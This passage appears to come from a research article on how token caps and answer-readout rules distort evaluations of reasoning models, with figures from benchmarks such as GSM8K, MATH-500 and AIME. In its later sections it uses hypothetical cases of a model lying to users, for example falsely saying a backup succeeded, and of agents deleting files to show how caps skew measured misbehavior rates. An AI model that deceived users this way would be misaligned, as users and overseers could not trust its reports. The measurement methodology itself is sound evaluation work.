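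A replay removes this noise, because all the caps share one trace. It also shows the trace's natural length and the answer the model reached without a cap. However, the researcher has to generate every trace in full, and the results at different caps are not independent. Ten cuts in each of 100 traces give only 100 samples of the model's reasoning, and an unusual trace affects all ten points on the curve.

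### Finished runs and cut runs

Let *L* be the natural length of a run and *b* the cap. If *L* is no greater than *b*, the run ends by itself and a hidden cap changes nothing. Only runs with *L* greater than *b* can come out differently. (When the limit covers the whole reply, *L* counts the answer as well.)

Write *F*(*b*) for the share of runs that finish by *b*. Let *a*_c be the accuracy of the finished runs, whose traces are complete, and *a*_t the accuracy of the truncated ones. Every run belongs to exactly one group, so the overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

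accuracy(*b*) = *F*(*b*) · *a*_c + (1 − *F*(*b*)) · *a*_t.

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking runs finished and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the 62.6% that the limit cut off, 31.8% were correct. The formula gives

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1%. With thinking on, it was nearly always right when it finished, and almost all of the shortfall came from runs it could not finish. The two totals alone could mislead a reader into thinking that reasoning makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

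The effect of the cap itself takes one more quantity. Let *a*_u be the accuracy that the cut runs would have reached uncut. Finished runs are the same with and without the cap, so they drop out of the comparison, and

effect of the cap = (1 − *F*(*b*)) · (*a*_t − *a*_u).

A replay measures *a*_u directly. For fresh runs, the score at a much higher cap can stand in for the uncapped score. At 2,048 tokens, about 93% of Qwen3-8B's thinking runs finished and the model scored 93.1%. If the runs that finished within 512 tokens kept their answers, the others were right (93.1 − 0.374 × 99.0) / 0.626 = 89.6% of the time at the higher cap. The 512-token cap therefore lowered their accuracy from roughly 90% to 32%, and the overall score by 0.626 × 57.8, or about 36 points.

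By the same calculation, about 58 points of the 67-point gap between finished and cut runs come from the interruption. The other nine remain even when nearly all the runs can finish, presumably because the longer traces belong to harder problems. These figures are approximate because a few runs were still unfinished at 2,048 tokens and the two scores may come from slightly different set-ups.

These formulas apply to any behavior that can be counted as present or absent, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. They also imply that if only 10% of runs are longer than the cap, the cap can change the overall rate by at most 10 percentage points. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests without a cap and 78% with one, and the cap reached only a tenth of the runs, refusals in those runs may have fallen from 80% to 60%. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that reasoning length doesn't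 matter unless the researcher also reports how many runs the cap cut off.

Two models can also get similar scores for different reasons. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 59.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%. The distilled model finished on most problems but got many wrong. It needed a forced answer on only 13.0% of the problems, and doubling the limit raised its score only to 63.8%. Qwen3-8B mostly reached the limit before finishing, and its score rose to 93.1% with four times the tokens.

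The share of finished runs depends on how researchers define finishing. *The Coupling Tax* counts a run as finished only if it used less than 95% of its limit. Counting every run that ended before the limit raises the share at 512 tokens from 37.4% to 41.3%. Recording whether the model produced the token that ends its reply would avoid a threshold.

### When thinking catches up

Setting the capped accuracy equal to the accuracy without thinking, *a*_n, gives the share of runs that must finish before the two modes draw level:

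*F*(*b*) = (*a*_n − *a*_t) / (*a*_c − *a*_t).

With the figures for 512 tokens, this is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. The two modes drew level at 2,048 tokens, where about 93% of thinking runs finished.

The necessary cap depends on the task. The experimenters also tested Qwen3-8B on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, choosing ones about logic, dates, causes and the tracking of objects:

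| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy with thinking (%) | Accuracy without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.6 | 49.9 |
| 512 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| 1,024 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| 2,048 | 86.0 | 75.1 |

A study with a 512-token cap would find that thinking lowers the score by 21 points, while one with a 2,048-token cap would find that it raises the score by 11. The reversal was larger on a task that involved tracking objects as they change places. At 256 tokens, the model scored 0.8% with thinking and 88.8% without it, but at 2,048 it scored 99.2% with thinking and 94.8% without.

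The breakdown is less useful for predicting scores at untested caps. It always reproduces the observed score, because it only divides that score into two parts, but *a*_c and *a*_t change with the cap. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the values measured at 512 tokens predicted the score at 2,048 to within a point. On MATH-500, the prediction for 2,048 from values measured at 1,024 was off by about 12 points, mainly because the accuracy of cut runs rose from 17.8% to 36.5%. The extra thousand tokens evidently brought many of the unfinished solutions close to an answer.

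### Why larger models can look worse

The same cap interrupts more runs in a model that writes longer traces. *The Coupling Tax* reports these results for GSM8K at 512 tokens:

| Model | Thinking runs finished (%) | Accuracy with thinking (%) | Accuracy without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.4 | 56.9 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 1 | 15.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 18.4 | 95.5 |

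With thinking on, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 38.5 points below the 8-billion-parameter model, although it scored slightly higher with thinking off. Since 99.3% of its thinking runs were unfinished at 512 tokens, its score with thinking on almost entirely reflects what the experimenters could recover from those tokens.

Suppose the 27B model had finished as many runs as the 8B model and got 99% of those right, while its cut runs stayed at their actual accuracy of 17.8%. It would have scored 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 17.8% = 48.2%. The difference in the share of finished runs would then account for about 30 of the 38.5 points. Most of the rest could come from the cut runs getting less far into the solution, since 512 tokens is a smaller part of a longer trace.

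Results at a higher cap support this explanation. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and 200 problems, the 27B model finished 147 thinking runs and got 144 (98.0%) right, the same accuracy as with thinking off. The 53 runs that hit the cap were 58.5% correct, which lowered the total to 87.5%. The finished runs were probably on easier problems, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the model reasons well on everything. But the low score at 512 tokens isn't evidence that it reasons worse than the smaller model.

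The authors conclude that the penalty grows with model size, but their argument for this is weaker. The 9B and 27B models come from a newer generation, Qwen3.5, and the 9B model scored lower than the 27B one. Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation as the 8B model and four times its size, scored 60.0% at 512 tokens in a smaller test of 120 problems. So the newer generation's longer traces seem to explain the drop better than size does. The 8B and 27B scores are also not strictly comparable, because the authors let the 27B model write up to 32 more tokens to state an answer after the cut, but searched the 8B model's unfinished text for a number.

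To compare models, researchers can set a separate cap for each one so that the same share of runs finishes. The median GSM8K trace was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B, so caps at those lengths would interrupt half the runs of each. The models would then be interrupted equally often but have different token limits. There is a case for also reporting results under a shared cap, which compares the models at the same token limit.

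### Survivor selection

Runs still going at 1,000 tokens are not a random sample, for the same reasons that long uncapped traces are not. Comparing only the unfinished runs, or only the finished ones, at different lengths creates a bias called survivor selection.

In an invented set of 100 questions, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. On the easy questions, every trace ends at 300 tokens, and a forced answer at any point would be right 95% of the time. On the hard ones, every trace runs to 3,000 tokens, and a forced answer at any point would be right 40% of the time. Reasoning therefore has no effect on accuracy in either group. At 200 tokens, all 100 runs are still going, and 73% of their forced answers are right (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40%). At 500 tokens, only the hard questions remain, and accuracy is 40%. A graph of the runs still going would show accuracy falling from 73% to 40% as the model reasons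 longer.

Carrying forward the answers of finished runs corrects the graph. At 500 tokens, the researcher counts the 60 completed answers together with the 40 forced ones, and the result stays at 73%. Each point then shows what the model does with up to that many tokens. A researcher who wants to know what happens within long traces can instead choose only the runs that exceed the largest cap and follow them through every smaller cap. The sample then stays the same at every cap, but the result applies only to questions that produce long traces.

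Comparing only finished runs creates the same bias. On MATH-500, only one of Qwen3-8B's thinking runs finished within 1,024 tokens, and it was correct. At 2,048 tokens, 89 runs (17.8%) had finished, and accuracy among them had fallen from 100% to 78.7%, while the model's overall accuracy rose from 18.0% to 44.0%. The 100% figure rests on one problem, but we would expect a fall anyway, because a higher cap lets runs on harder problems finish.

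The same caution applies to comparing the 99.0% accuracy of finished runs on GSM8K with the 93.1% that the model achieved without thinking, because the first figure covers only the problems with short traces and the second covers all of them. *The Coupling Tax* acknowledges this and suggests comparing both modes on the same problems, separately for those where the thinking run finished and those where it did not.

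Average length is misleading too. The thinking runs used an average of 744 tokens on GSM8K with a cap of 2,048, but that average counts every cut run as if it had ended at the cap. The natural average is higher by an unknown amount. The paper estimates the distribution of lengths with the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The method treats each cut run as having lasted at least as long as the cap. The median is reliable if fewer than half the runs hit the cap, but the method cannot recover the distribution beyond it.

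### Traces that never end

For some runs, *L* is infinite because the model repeats itself or keeps rechecking until it fills its context, the maximum amount of text it can handle. The Mellum 2 developers capped the small Qwen models at 32,000 tokens for this reason.

*F*(*b*) then levels off below 100%, and no cap is high enough to let every run finish. If 20% of a model's traces never end, at least 20% of the answers behind its score are forced or missing at any cap. An "uncapped" baseline for such a model is still capped by the context window, and even a score at a 32,000-token cap partly measures interrupted reasoning.

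A run that never ends cannot be cut at a fraction of its trace, because it has no full length. Leaving such runs out would remove the questions on which the model gets stuck. At a low cap, researchers may not notice them. Only 56.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking runs on GSM8K finished within 2,048 tokens, and it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how many of the rest were long solutions and how many were endless loops. Continuing a sample of the cut runs to a much higher limit and checking the text for repetition would give some idea of the proportions.

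Training can also hide the problem. Kojic and colleagues excluded overlong replies so that the model would not learn from attempts that had only failed because they reached the token limit. This is sensible for judging correctness, but it meant that traces over the limit received no direct penalty. Only the reduced rewards for replies just under the limit discouraged long traces.

### Which models allow it

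To force an answer from a partial trace, a researcher has to control the text the model continues from, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. Wu and colleagues forced answers this way from models in the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Magistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families. Comparing capped reasoning with none also requires a setting that turns thinking off, which Qwen3 has. Because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lacks one, *The Coupling Tax* shows how the cap affected that model but not whether it would have done better without thinking.

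Companies that host closed models give outsiders less control. Some Claude models accept a thinking budget in tokens, but *Extended thinking*, in Anthropic's 2026 developer documentation, describes the budget as a target rather than a strict cap. Claude may stop well before reaching it, and the hard ceiling is a separate limit on total output, including thinking. A researcher who plots behavior against the requested budget therefore has to check how many tokens the model actually used.

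Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward do not support such a budget, and a request that includes one returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Users can choose an effort level instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides whether to think and how much.

Claude Sonnet 5 thinks by default on Amazon's cloud service, which can spoil a baseline meant to run without reasoning. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that leaving out the thinking setting does not turn thinking off. A budget of zero doesn't work either, because the service rejects token budgets for this model. Researchers have to disable thinking explicitly.

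OpenAI's models also use effort levels. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide for developers who connect to several companies' models, lists levels from low to maximum, and Docker's software rejects token counts for OpenAI models. Older OpenAI reasoning models produce hidden reasoning even when the user asks for no thinking, and those tokens count against the output limit.

The output limit is a poor substitute for a cap on reasoning, because a hosted model that reaches it while thinking stops without giving an answer. Every cut run then counts as wrong, and the formula reduces to *F*(*b*) · *a*_c. Under that rule, Qwen3-8B would have scored 37.0% on GSM8K at 512 tokens instead of 56.9%, with the same reasoning.

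Researchers also cannot easily get around this by returning a partial trace to the company's model and asking it to continue, because the interfaces are closed, as Wu and colleagues found. They instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini write its thinking in marked fields inside its answer, where they could cut it. They do not consider this a faithful replacement for interrupting the model's own reasoning, and such text is more like the prompted traces of 2023 than a thinking block.

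## Getting an answer out of an unfinished trace

When a cap stops a trace, the researcher has some reasoning but usually no answer. The rule for getting an answer from the trace is called the readout. Some readouts only search the existing text, while others have the model, or a second model, write more text or choose an answer. Each has its own bias. If many runs are unfinished, changing the readout can change a score more than changing the amount of reasoning does.

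### Counting a missing answer as wrong, or leaving it out

The simplest rule is to count a run as wrong if it contains no answer. This suits a developer, whose users need an answer. But in a study of reasoning, it treats failing to solve the problem and failing to finish before the cap as the same failure. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which examines models that lose their explicit reasoning during fine-tuning, records an incomplete trace as a structural failure, without claiming that the partial reasoning is wrong.

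Some answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the cap. In one of that paper's tests, 41.8% of replies from the model Olmo-3-7B had an incomplete trace, and nearly all of those had reached the token limit. In another, 55.1% were incomplete, but only 0.4% of replies had reached the limit. The other incomplete replies ended before the model closed its thinking block, so a higher cap would not have helped.

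Counting missing answers as wrong also penalizes some models more than others. On *ATLAS* (2025), a set of hard science questions, 1.58% of answers from OpenAI's o3 were incomplete, compared with over 8% and over 10% for two other models.

Leaving out the missing answers removes this penalty but introduces survivor selection, because most of them come from long traces. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models were asked to return a whole number. On items beyond the models' reliable range, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens when the answer was correct, 2,700 when it was wrong and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Nearly all the traces without a number ended at the cap.

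The two rules can even rank models in opposite orders. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, shrink reasoning models by storing most of their weights in about two bits each instead of sixteen. They compared an early ThinkBit version of Qwen3-1.7B with Q2_K, a larger compressed version of the same model that anyone can download. Each model answered the MATH-500 problems four times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt:

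| | ThinkBit version | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that closed (%) | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Accuracy, unclosed traces counted as wrong (%) | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Accuracy, unclosed traces left out (%) | 54.2 | 74.7 |

The ThinkBit version is 4.8 points ahead of Q2_K under the first rule and 20.5 points behind under the second. Neither result shows which model reasons better, because the first rule rewards finishing and the second scores Q2_K only on the problems it finished, which were probably the easier ones.

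A token cap can also distort comparisons between experimental conditions. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how models find and use related problems, the cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra context and 38.6% when it didn't. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over the complete ones. The researchers discarded the pilot because they couldn't separate any effect of the context on accuracy from its effect on truncation.

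### Searching the unfinished text

A more generous readout takes the last number or option that the trace mentions. This finds the right answer if the cap falls just after the model has reached its result, but an earlier cap makes it return whichever number or option came last. In the Huhulian television problem, a trace cut after "0.24 × 0.3 =" would give the answer 0.3.

*The Coupling Tax* used this rule only when it found no boxed answer and neither of two other markers. With the rule, Qwen3-8B got the 56.9% reported earlier for GSM8K at 512 tokens. Without it, *The Coupling Tax* reports a score below 6%, which it attributes to cut traces containing no readable answer. That can explain only part of the drop, because the finished runs alone were enough for a score of 37%. The stricter rules must have missed most of the finished answers too, presumably because the model stated them in an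 ordinary sentence. Part of the 50-point difference therefore comes from formatting rather than the cap.

If a parser accepts any number, a low rate of unreadable answers is weak evidence that it found real answers, because mathematical text is full of numbers. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar list of rules ending with "the last standalone number", and fewer than 0.1% of its GSM8K outputs were unreadable. Its prompt adds "Final answer:", which makes the last number more likely to be a real answer than it would be without the prompt.

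The same problem affects models that grade other models' work. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, one such judge hit its token cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the parser still extracted a verdict. The researchers excluded the whole condition because a parsed verdict does not show that the judge had reached a conclusion.

A scoring program may also assign a default answer when it can't read the model's reply. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied the prompts, token limits and parsers that surround a model during a test, which they call its harness. They deliberately reintroduced a fault from an earlier project, in which the scoring program counted unreadable replies as option A on questions about whether a person had survived ten years. This raised Qwen3-14B's measured accuracy on a set of questions about aging from 23.9% to 47.6%. The inflation recurred on new questions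 scored with the same program, so replicating the result would not have exposed the fault. Xu and Chen also note that the standard scorer for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, assigns a random option to an empty answer.

### Closing the block and asking for an answer

The researcher can instead close the thinking block and let the model write its answer freely. The model can then explain itself, express doubt or refuse, much as it would after a finished trace. But it may keep reasoning in the answer, so the result can reflect more reasoning than the cap allowed. The answer also needs its own token limit and a parser.

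Starting the answer with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:" or "The answer is (", leaves the model less room for further reasoning and makes the answer easier to parse. But a model that has only restated the problem will still complete the phrase, so a guess looks the same as a conclusion.

Forcing an answer changed the comparison in *ThinkBit*. For this test, Sukthanker and Cameron had each model always choose its most probable token. They stopped the reasoning at limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer, then compared the results with runs that had up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. The MATH-500 scores, in percent, included:

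| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Forced at 1,000 | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | Unforced, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| ThinkBit, 0.52 GB | 40.6 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Q2_K, 0.78 GB | 41.4 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 27.8 |

Without forcing, Q2_K scores 27.8% and trails the ThinkBit version by 11.2 points. With a forced answer at 16,000 tokens, it scores 41.4% and the two are level. Q2_K did better with half the token limit because the researchers obtained answers from traces it would not have finished on its own. The two Q2_K scores therefore don't show that reasoning beyond 16,000 tokens does harm.

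Q2_K also scored the same when forced at 1,000 tokens as at 16,000, so the additional reasoning had no net effect on its forced-answer score. The uncompressed model gained almost 16 points from the additional reasoning, though its score of 74.2% after only 1,000 tokens may partly reflect work it did while writing its answer.

Xu and Chen tested forced closing in preregistered studies, fixing their hypotheses and decision rules before running the models on the test questions. They ran four models on three sets of questions, for twelve combinations. In the ordinary capped setting, the trace and answer shared 512 tokens. In the forced setting, vLLM ended the thinking after 512 tokens, and the model then had up to 1,500 more for its answer. Forcing reduced truncation and increased the share of readable answers, each by more than five points, in nine of the twelve combinations.

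However, the forced setting allowed up to 2,012 tokens in total rather than 512, and Xu and Chen say their result supports only the combined effect of forced closing and a larger allowance. In a third setting, with 1,536 tokens in total and no forced closing, 34.1% of Qwen3-14B's answers to the aging questions were readable. With forced closing, 70.5% were readable, even though the model could spend at most 512 tokens on the trace. The total allowances still differed, but forced closing probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

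Forcing made the answers readable, and accuracy in that comparison rose from 23.5% to 40.4%. That was still below the 53.9% that giving the same answer to every question of a given type would have scored.

The same study also separates readability from correctness when it compares capped thinking with thinking turned off and a limit of 1,500 tokens. It divides the change in accuracy into three parts, according to which answers were readable. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, turning thinking off raised accuracy on GSM8K by 10.8 points overall. Questions where only the non-thinking answer was readable contributed +19.7 points, those where both were readable contributed −3.6, and those where only the thinking answer was readable contributed −5.3. Thinking was therefore slightly better on the questions where both answers were readable.

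In seven of the twelve combinations, most of the gain from turning thinking off came from newly readable answers. The two settings produce different text, so the unreadable replies may not have contained the right answers.

### Comparing the options' probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can compare the probabilities of the option letters instead of having the model write an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. This always gives an answer and needs no parser, but it discards everything else the model might have written.

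Suppose that after the cut a model gives 90% probability to "I", as the start of "I'm not sure yet", and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% to the letters A, B, C and D. The readout records A. If the researcher rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%, A appears to have 40% support. Reporting their total before rescaling, here only 10%, would show that the model was unlikely to give a letter next.

The chosen letter can also contradict the trace. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) had small reasoning models choose bids in auctions, while a program independently computed the best bid. The paper sorts the wrong answers from traces stopped at 768 tokens into categories. In one, the trace evaluated every option and ranked the best bid first, but the model then chose another bid. In another, the trace had ranked the best bid first but had not evaluated every option. To separate readout errors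 from reasoning errors, the researchers also score the answer stated in the trace, if there is one, instead of the letter.

In the unfinished cases, the letter isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model might have gone on to choose a bid it hadn't yet evaluated. Where the list was complete, the trace and the letter disagree, and researchers who recorded only letters would attribute this to poor reasoning.

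*ThinkBit* offers weaker evidence that probability scores can miss differences in written reasoning. When the researchers removed parts of the compression procedure, the average on seven probability-scored tests stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, while accuracy on MATH-500, where the model writes out its reasoning, fell from 43.0% to between 32.1% and 37.0%. But the two results come from different questions, so the gap may reflect what the tests demand as well as how the researchers scored the answers.

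Written answers don't always follow from the trace either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports that in 434 of 697 incorrect traces, the model's number could not be derived from its visible reasoning. Some of these traces were cut short, others contained no arithmetic, and others contradicted the number that followed. So when a letter and a written answer disagree, the written answer isn't necessarily right.

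### Giving the trace to a separate call

The researcher can also give the partial trace to a fresh call, as ordinary text, and ask for an answer. *The Coupling Tax* does this with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The model first tried each of the 500 problems with thinking off and a limit of 512 tokens. It finished on 216, and the researchers kept those answers. It then tried the rest with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and finished on another 127. For the remaining 157, a fresh call with thinking off received the unfinished trace and wrote the answer.

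The whole procedure scored 74.0%, against 71.0% for thinking mode alone with the same cap, but this gain also includes the effect of the first attempt without thinking. A fairer comparison is with a procedure that makes the same first attempt but has no separate answering call. That procedure scored 71.8%, which is 2.2 points, or 11 problems, lower. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the answering call handled 259 unfinished traces, and the difference grew to 12.2 points (67.2% against 55.0%).

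When the researchers gave the answering call up to 512 tokens and a second try where extraction had failed, the score rose to 78.8%, even though the limit on the trace stayed the same. The answering call may therefore do at least some of the problem-solving, rather than just copy a result from the trace.

If a different model does the answering, its own knowledge affects the result, so measuring what the trace contributes requires a baseline in which that model sees only the question. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave partial traces to three separate models that had to choose an answer. In 6,597 cases, all three models were right after seeing only the question, so their correct answers after reading a trace are not evidence about the trace. In 3,455 other cases, all three were wrong from the question alone. Two of the models corrected 12.8% and 14.5% of these after reading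 the first 10% of the trace, and about 34% after reading all of it.

Using a separate call to read the trace and answer is harder to justify for questions about behavior. If a second model refuses a harmful request after reading the first model's trace, the refusal may come from the second model's training. Even when both calls use the same model, the new call presents the trace as text to work from, whereas forcing an answer presents it as the model's own thinking.

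### Whether unfinished reasoning misleads a model

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, claim that incomplete reasoning can be worse than none because it misleads the model. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics. For each combination of model, benchmark and reasoning style, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then set limits at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. They counted a reply as a success if its final answer matched the correct one, ignoring differences in notation.

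At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME competition problems with step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. At the 30% limit, it solved 7% with reasoning and 47% without it. At the 10% limit, Gemini solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without it. These differences are large, but the percentages fit a set of only thirty problems, which would make the first gap 5 problems against 16.

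The paper does not state whether the experimenters forced an answer from the cut replies, or how they scored replies without an answer. If they counted those as wrong, the 17% could be the share of problems that DeepSeek finished in time and got right, and the cut need not have misled it in any run. Grok's 83% at the 10% limit is also ambiguous because the paper gives no count of finished replies. Grok may reason well from a tenth of its usual tokens, or it may have finished more often.

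To show that partial reasoning misleads a model, researchers would need to force answers to the same questions with and without the partial trace, then count the right answers that turned wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* comes close to this test, but its three readers had not written the traces. In the 6,597 cases where all three were right at first, the first 10% of the trace made them abandon the right answer 2.2% to 5.4% of the time. Corrections outnumbered these losses. For one reader, the partial trace spoiled about 230 right answers and corrected about 440 wrong ones, and for another it spoiled about 360 and corrected about 500. These totals exclude questions on which the readers initially disagreed with one another.

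### Four misbehavior rates from the same runs

Missing answers usually lower a model's accuracy score because they count as wrong, but they make the model look safer in a test for misbehavior if they count as harmless.

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 runs for lies to the user. Half finish before the cap, and 20 of those 500 (4%) contain a lie. The cap cuts the other 500. If these had continued to the end, 100 of them (20%) would have contained a lie, but when the researcher forces an answer, only 50 (10%) do. The rate without a cap is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%. The rate with the cap depends on what the researcher does with the cut runs:

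| Treatment of the 500 cut runs | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Drop them | 20 / 500 | 4% |
| Force an answer | (20 + 50) / 1,000 | 7% |
| Leave them unknown | 20 / 1,000 to (20 + 500) / 1,000 | 2% to 52% |

The last row gives the lower and upper limits on the rate, which assume that none or all of the cut runs would contain a lie. If *F* is the share of runs that finish and *m* is the rate of misbehavior among them, the limits are *F* · *m* and *F* · *m* + (1 − *F*). The gap between them equals the share of cut runs. Here it is 50 points, which is too wide to be of much use, but it would be only five if 95% of runs had finished.

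Counting the cut runs as harmless also creates a false trend. As the researcher raises the cap until every run finishes, the measured rate climbs from 2% to 12%, so longer reasoning seems to make the model lie six times as often, although no trace has changed. With forced answers, the rise from 7% to 12% is a real difference between interrupted and completed runs, but the researcher can't tell whether the missing reasoning or the interruption caused it.

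An error of this kind nearly reversed a finding in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026). The test involved a trip to a car wash, and the model tended to recommend walking, overlooking that the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help. Between 45% and 95% of the thinking runs committed to the wrong answer, depending on the condition. But another 35 thinking runs committed to no answer, and the researchers read them and found that the limit had cut off 31 mid-thought. They regenerated all 210 thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and every run finished. The rate of wrong answers rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

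### Refusals, lies and actions

A short answer is enough to score a mathematics problem, but scoring behavior often requires more text. A model may decide to refuse only at the end of its trace. It hasn't lied until it tells someone something false, and an agent hasn't deleted a file until it issues the command. If the cap cuts off the trace before then, the behavior hasn't happened yet and a better parser can't find it, so forcing an answer produces the behavior rather than recovering it.

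A fixed format can also exclude an important response, such as a refusal or "I don't know". Suppose a user asks which of four household chemicals would do a neighbor the most harm. If the researcher starts the answer with "The answer is (", any of the four letters would help the user, and the model has no easy way to refuse. On an obscure factual question, the honest reply may be "I don't know", but the same opening pushes the model to present a guess as its answer. The researcher could add a fifth option to decline, but this changes the question and may encourage refusals, so the uncapped runs would need the option too.

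Searching the trace has the opposite problem, because models often mention an option in order to reject it. A trace might contain the sentence "I could tell the user that the backup succeeded, but that would be false." If the cap falls before "but", a keyword search or a judge model may record an intention to deceive. This mistake would be more likely with a model that carefully considers misconduct before rejecting it than with one that never mentions it.

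### Checking the readout

Researchers can detect many of these problems by reporting, for every cap and condition, how many runs gave a readable answer and why the others didn't. Xu and Chen call a reply truncated if it reached the token limit, and non-committed if it ended on its own without a readable answer. Across five settings, 23.8% of Qwen3-14B's test replies were non-committed. A higher cap would not have helped with those, and the parse rate alone would not distinguish them from truncated replies. Most model software reports why generation stopped, and *Retrieved but not ranked* recommends checking this after every experiment.

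Raising the cap may not eliminate missing answers, but it shows how much they affect the results. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of unreadable answers from 9.8% to 3.3%. The study aimed to identify problems that a model finds difficult, and its list of them hardly changed. The lists at the two caps overlapped by 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.88 for two evaluations at the same cap, so changing the cap affected the list no more than repeating the test did.

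Hand-labeled samples are useful where a parser always returns something. The reader should label cut runs from every cap, because parser errors may be common at one cap and rare at another, and should do so without seeing the parser's output. The sample also has to be large enough. If a reader finds no parser errors in 50 runs, the true error rate could still be about 6%, since the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the sample size. Where a parser applies several rules in turn, reporting each rule's accuracy separately shows whether the last-number rule is finding answers or guesses. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports accuracy this way for GSM8K.

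Another test is to read answers from the same traces with a second method. The researcher can try it first on finished traces, by removing the written answer and forcing a new one. If the two answers disagree, a lack of reasoning can't be the cause, so the disagreement roughly measures the readout's own error. On cut traces, the researcher can compare a forced letter with a freely written answer, or report the results twice, once with missing answers dropped and once with them counted as failures. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports the results both with and without missing answers, and it dropped only 347 of 15,377 cases, which limits how much the choice could change the result. If a trend across caps reverses when the readout changes, the data can't support a claim about reasoning length.

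## Whether the model stops reasoning when its thinking is closed

A 500-token cap limits a model to 500 tokens of reasoning only if the model stops reasoning when the software closes the thinking block, and some models often continue. After the inserted end-of-thinking token, the model may write a conclusion, a worked solution or more of the same deliberation. Wu and colleagues use the term "reasoning leakage" for reasoning that continues in the answer.

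### Longer answers after earlier cuts

Wu and colleagues ended their shortened traces in two ways. In one, they closed the thinking block and let the model answer freely. In the other, they also started the answer in a fixed format, a box for the result in mathematics and a code block in programming. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME competition, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. In a system prompt, they warned the models that a user might interrupt to request a solution, without saying when.

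Accuracy mostly rose with later cuts, as we would expect if the models were using the extra reasoning. But on AIME and LiveCodeBench, early cuts produced much longer answers, up to ten times the length of those after a full trace. The fixed format shortened answers and lowered accuracy in mathematics, but it had little effect in programming because the models reasoned in code comments.

In one example, the model had to decide, for each road in a network, whether closing it would lengthen the shortest route. After the cut, it wrote an ordinary program until it reached the test for such roads, which it had not yet worked out. Then, in dozens of comments, it proposed a condition, checked it against the sample data, found that it failed and tried another. In several comments it said it was stuck. The finished code comes at the end.

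A long answer isn't always leakage. A model that loses most of its trace has more of the solution left to explain, so even a normal explanation will be longer. Some of the extra text may also come too late to affect the answer. Qwen3-1.7B was asked for Caroline's age, given that Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. Forced to answer early, it boxed 12, then wrote a step-by-step explanation that ended with the correct answer, 24. The explanation could not have influenced the 12, but a parser that takes the last boxed number would give the model credit for 24.

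Asking for brief reasoning doesn't prevent leakage. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, which makes a model reason in terse notes. When they cut the trace at 30%, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

### Panic after a request to hurry

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues left the thinking block open and inserted a statement that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. The models could still continue reasoning, with no limit on its length. On hard problems, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes stopped almost at once and gave a wrong answer, a behavior the researchers call "panic".

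A run counted as panic if the model closed its thinking after using less than 1% of its remaining context. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through the trace, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. Thresholds between 0.5% and 2% gave similar rates, and the rule matched human labels in 90% of a sample of 50 runs. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B model, at 52.8% against about 31%, but showed less leakage.

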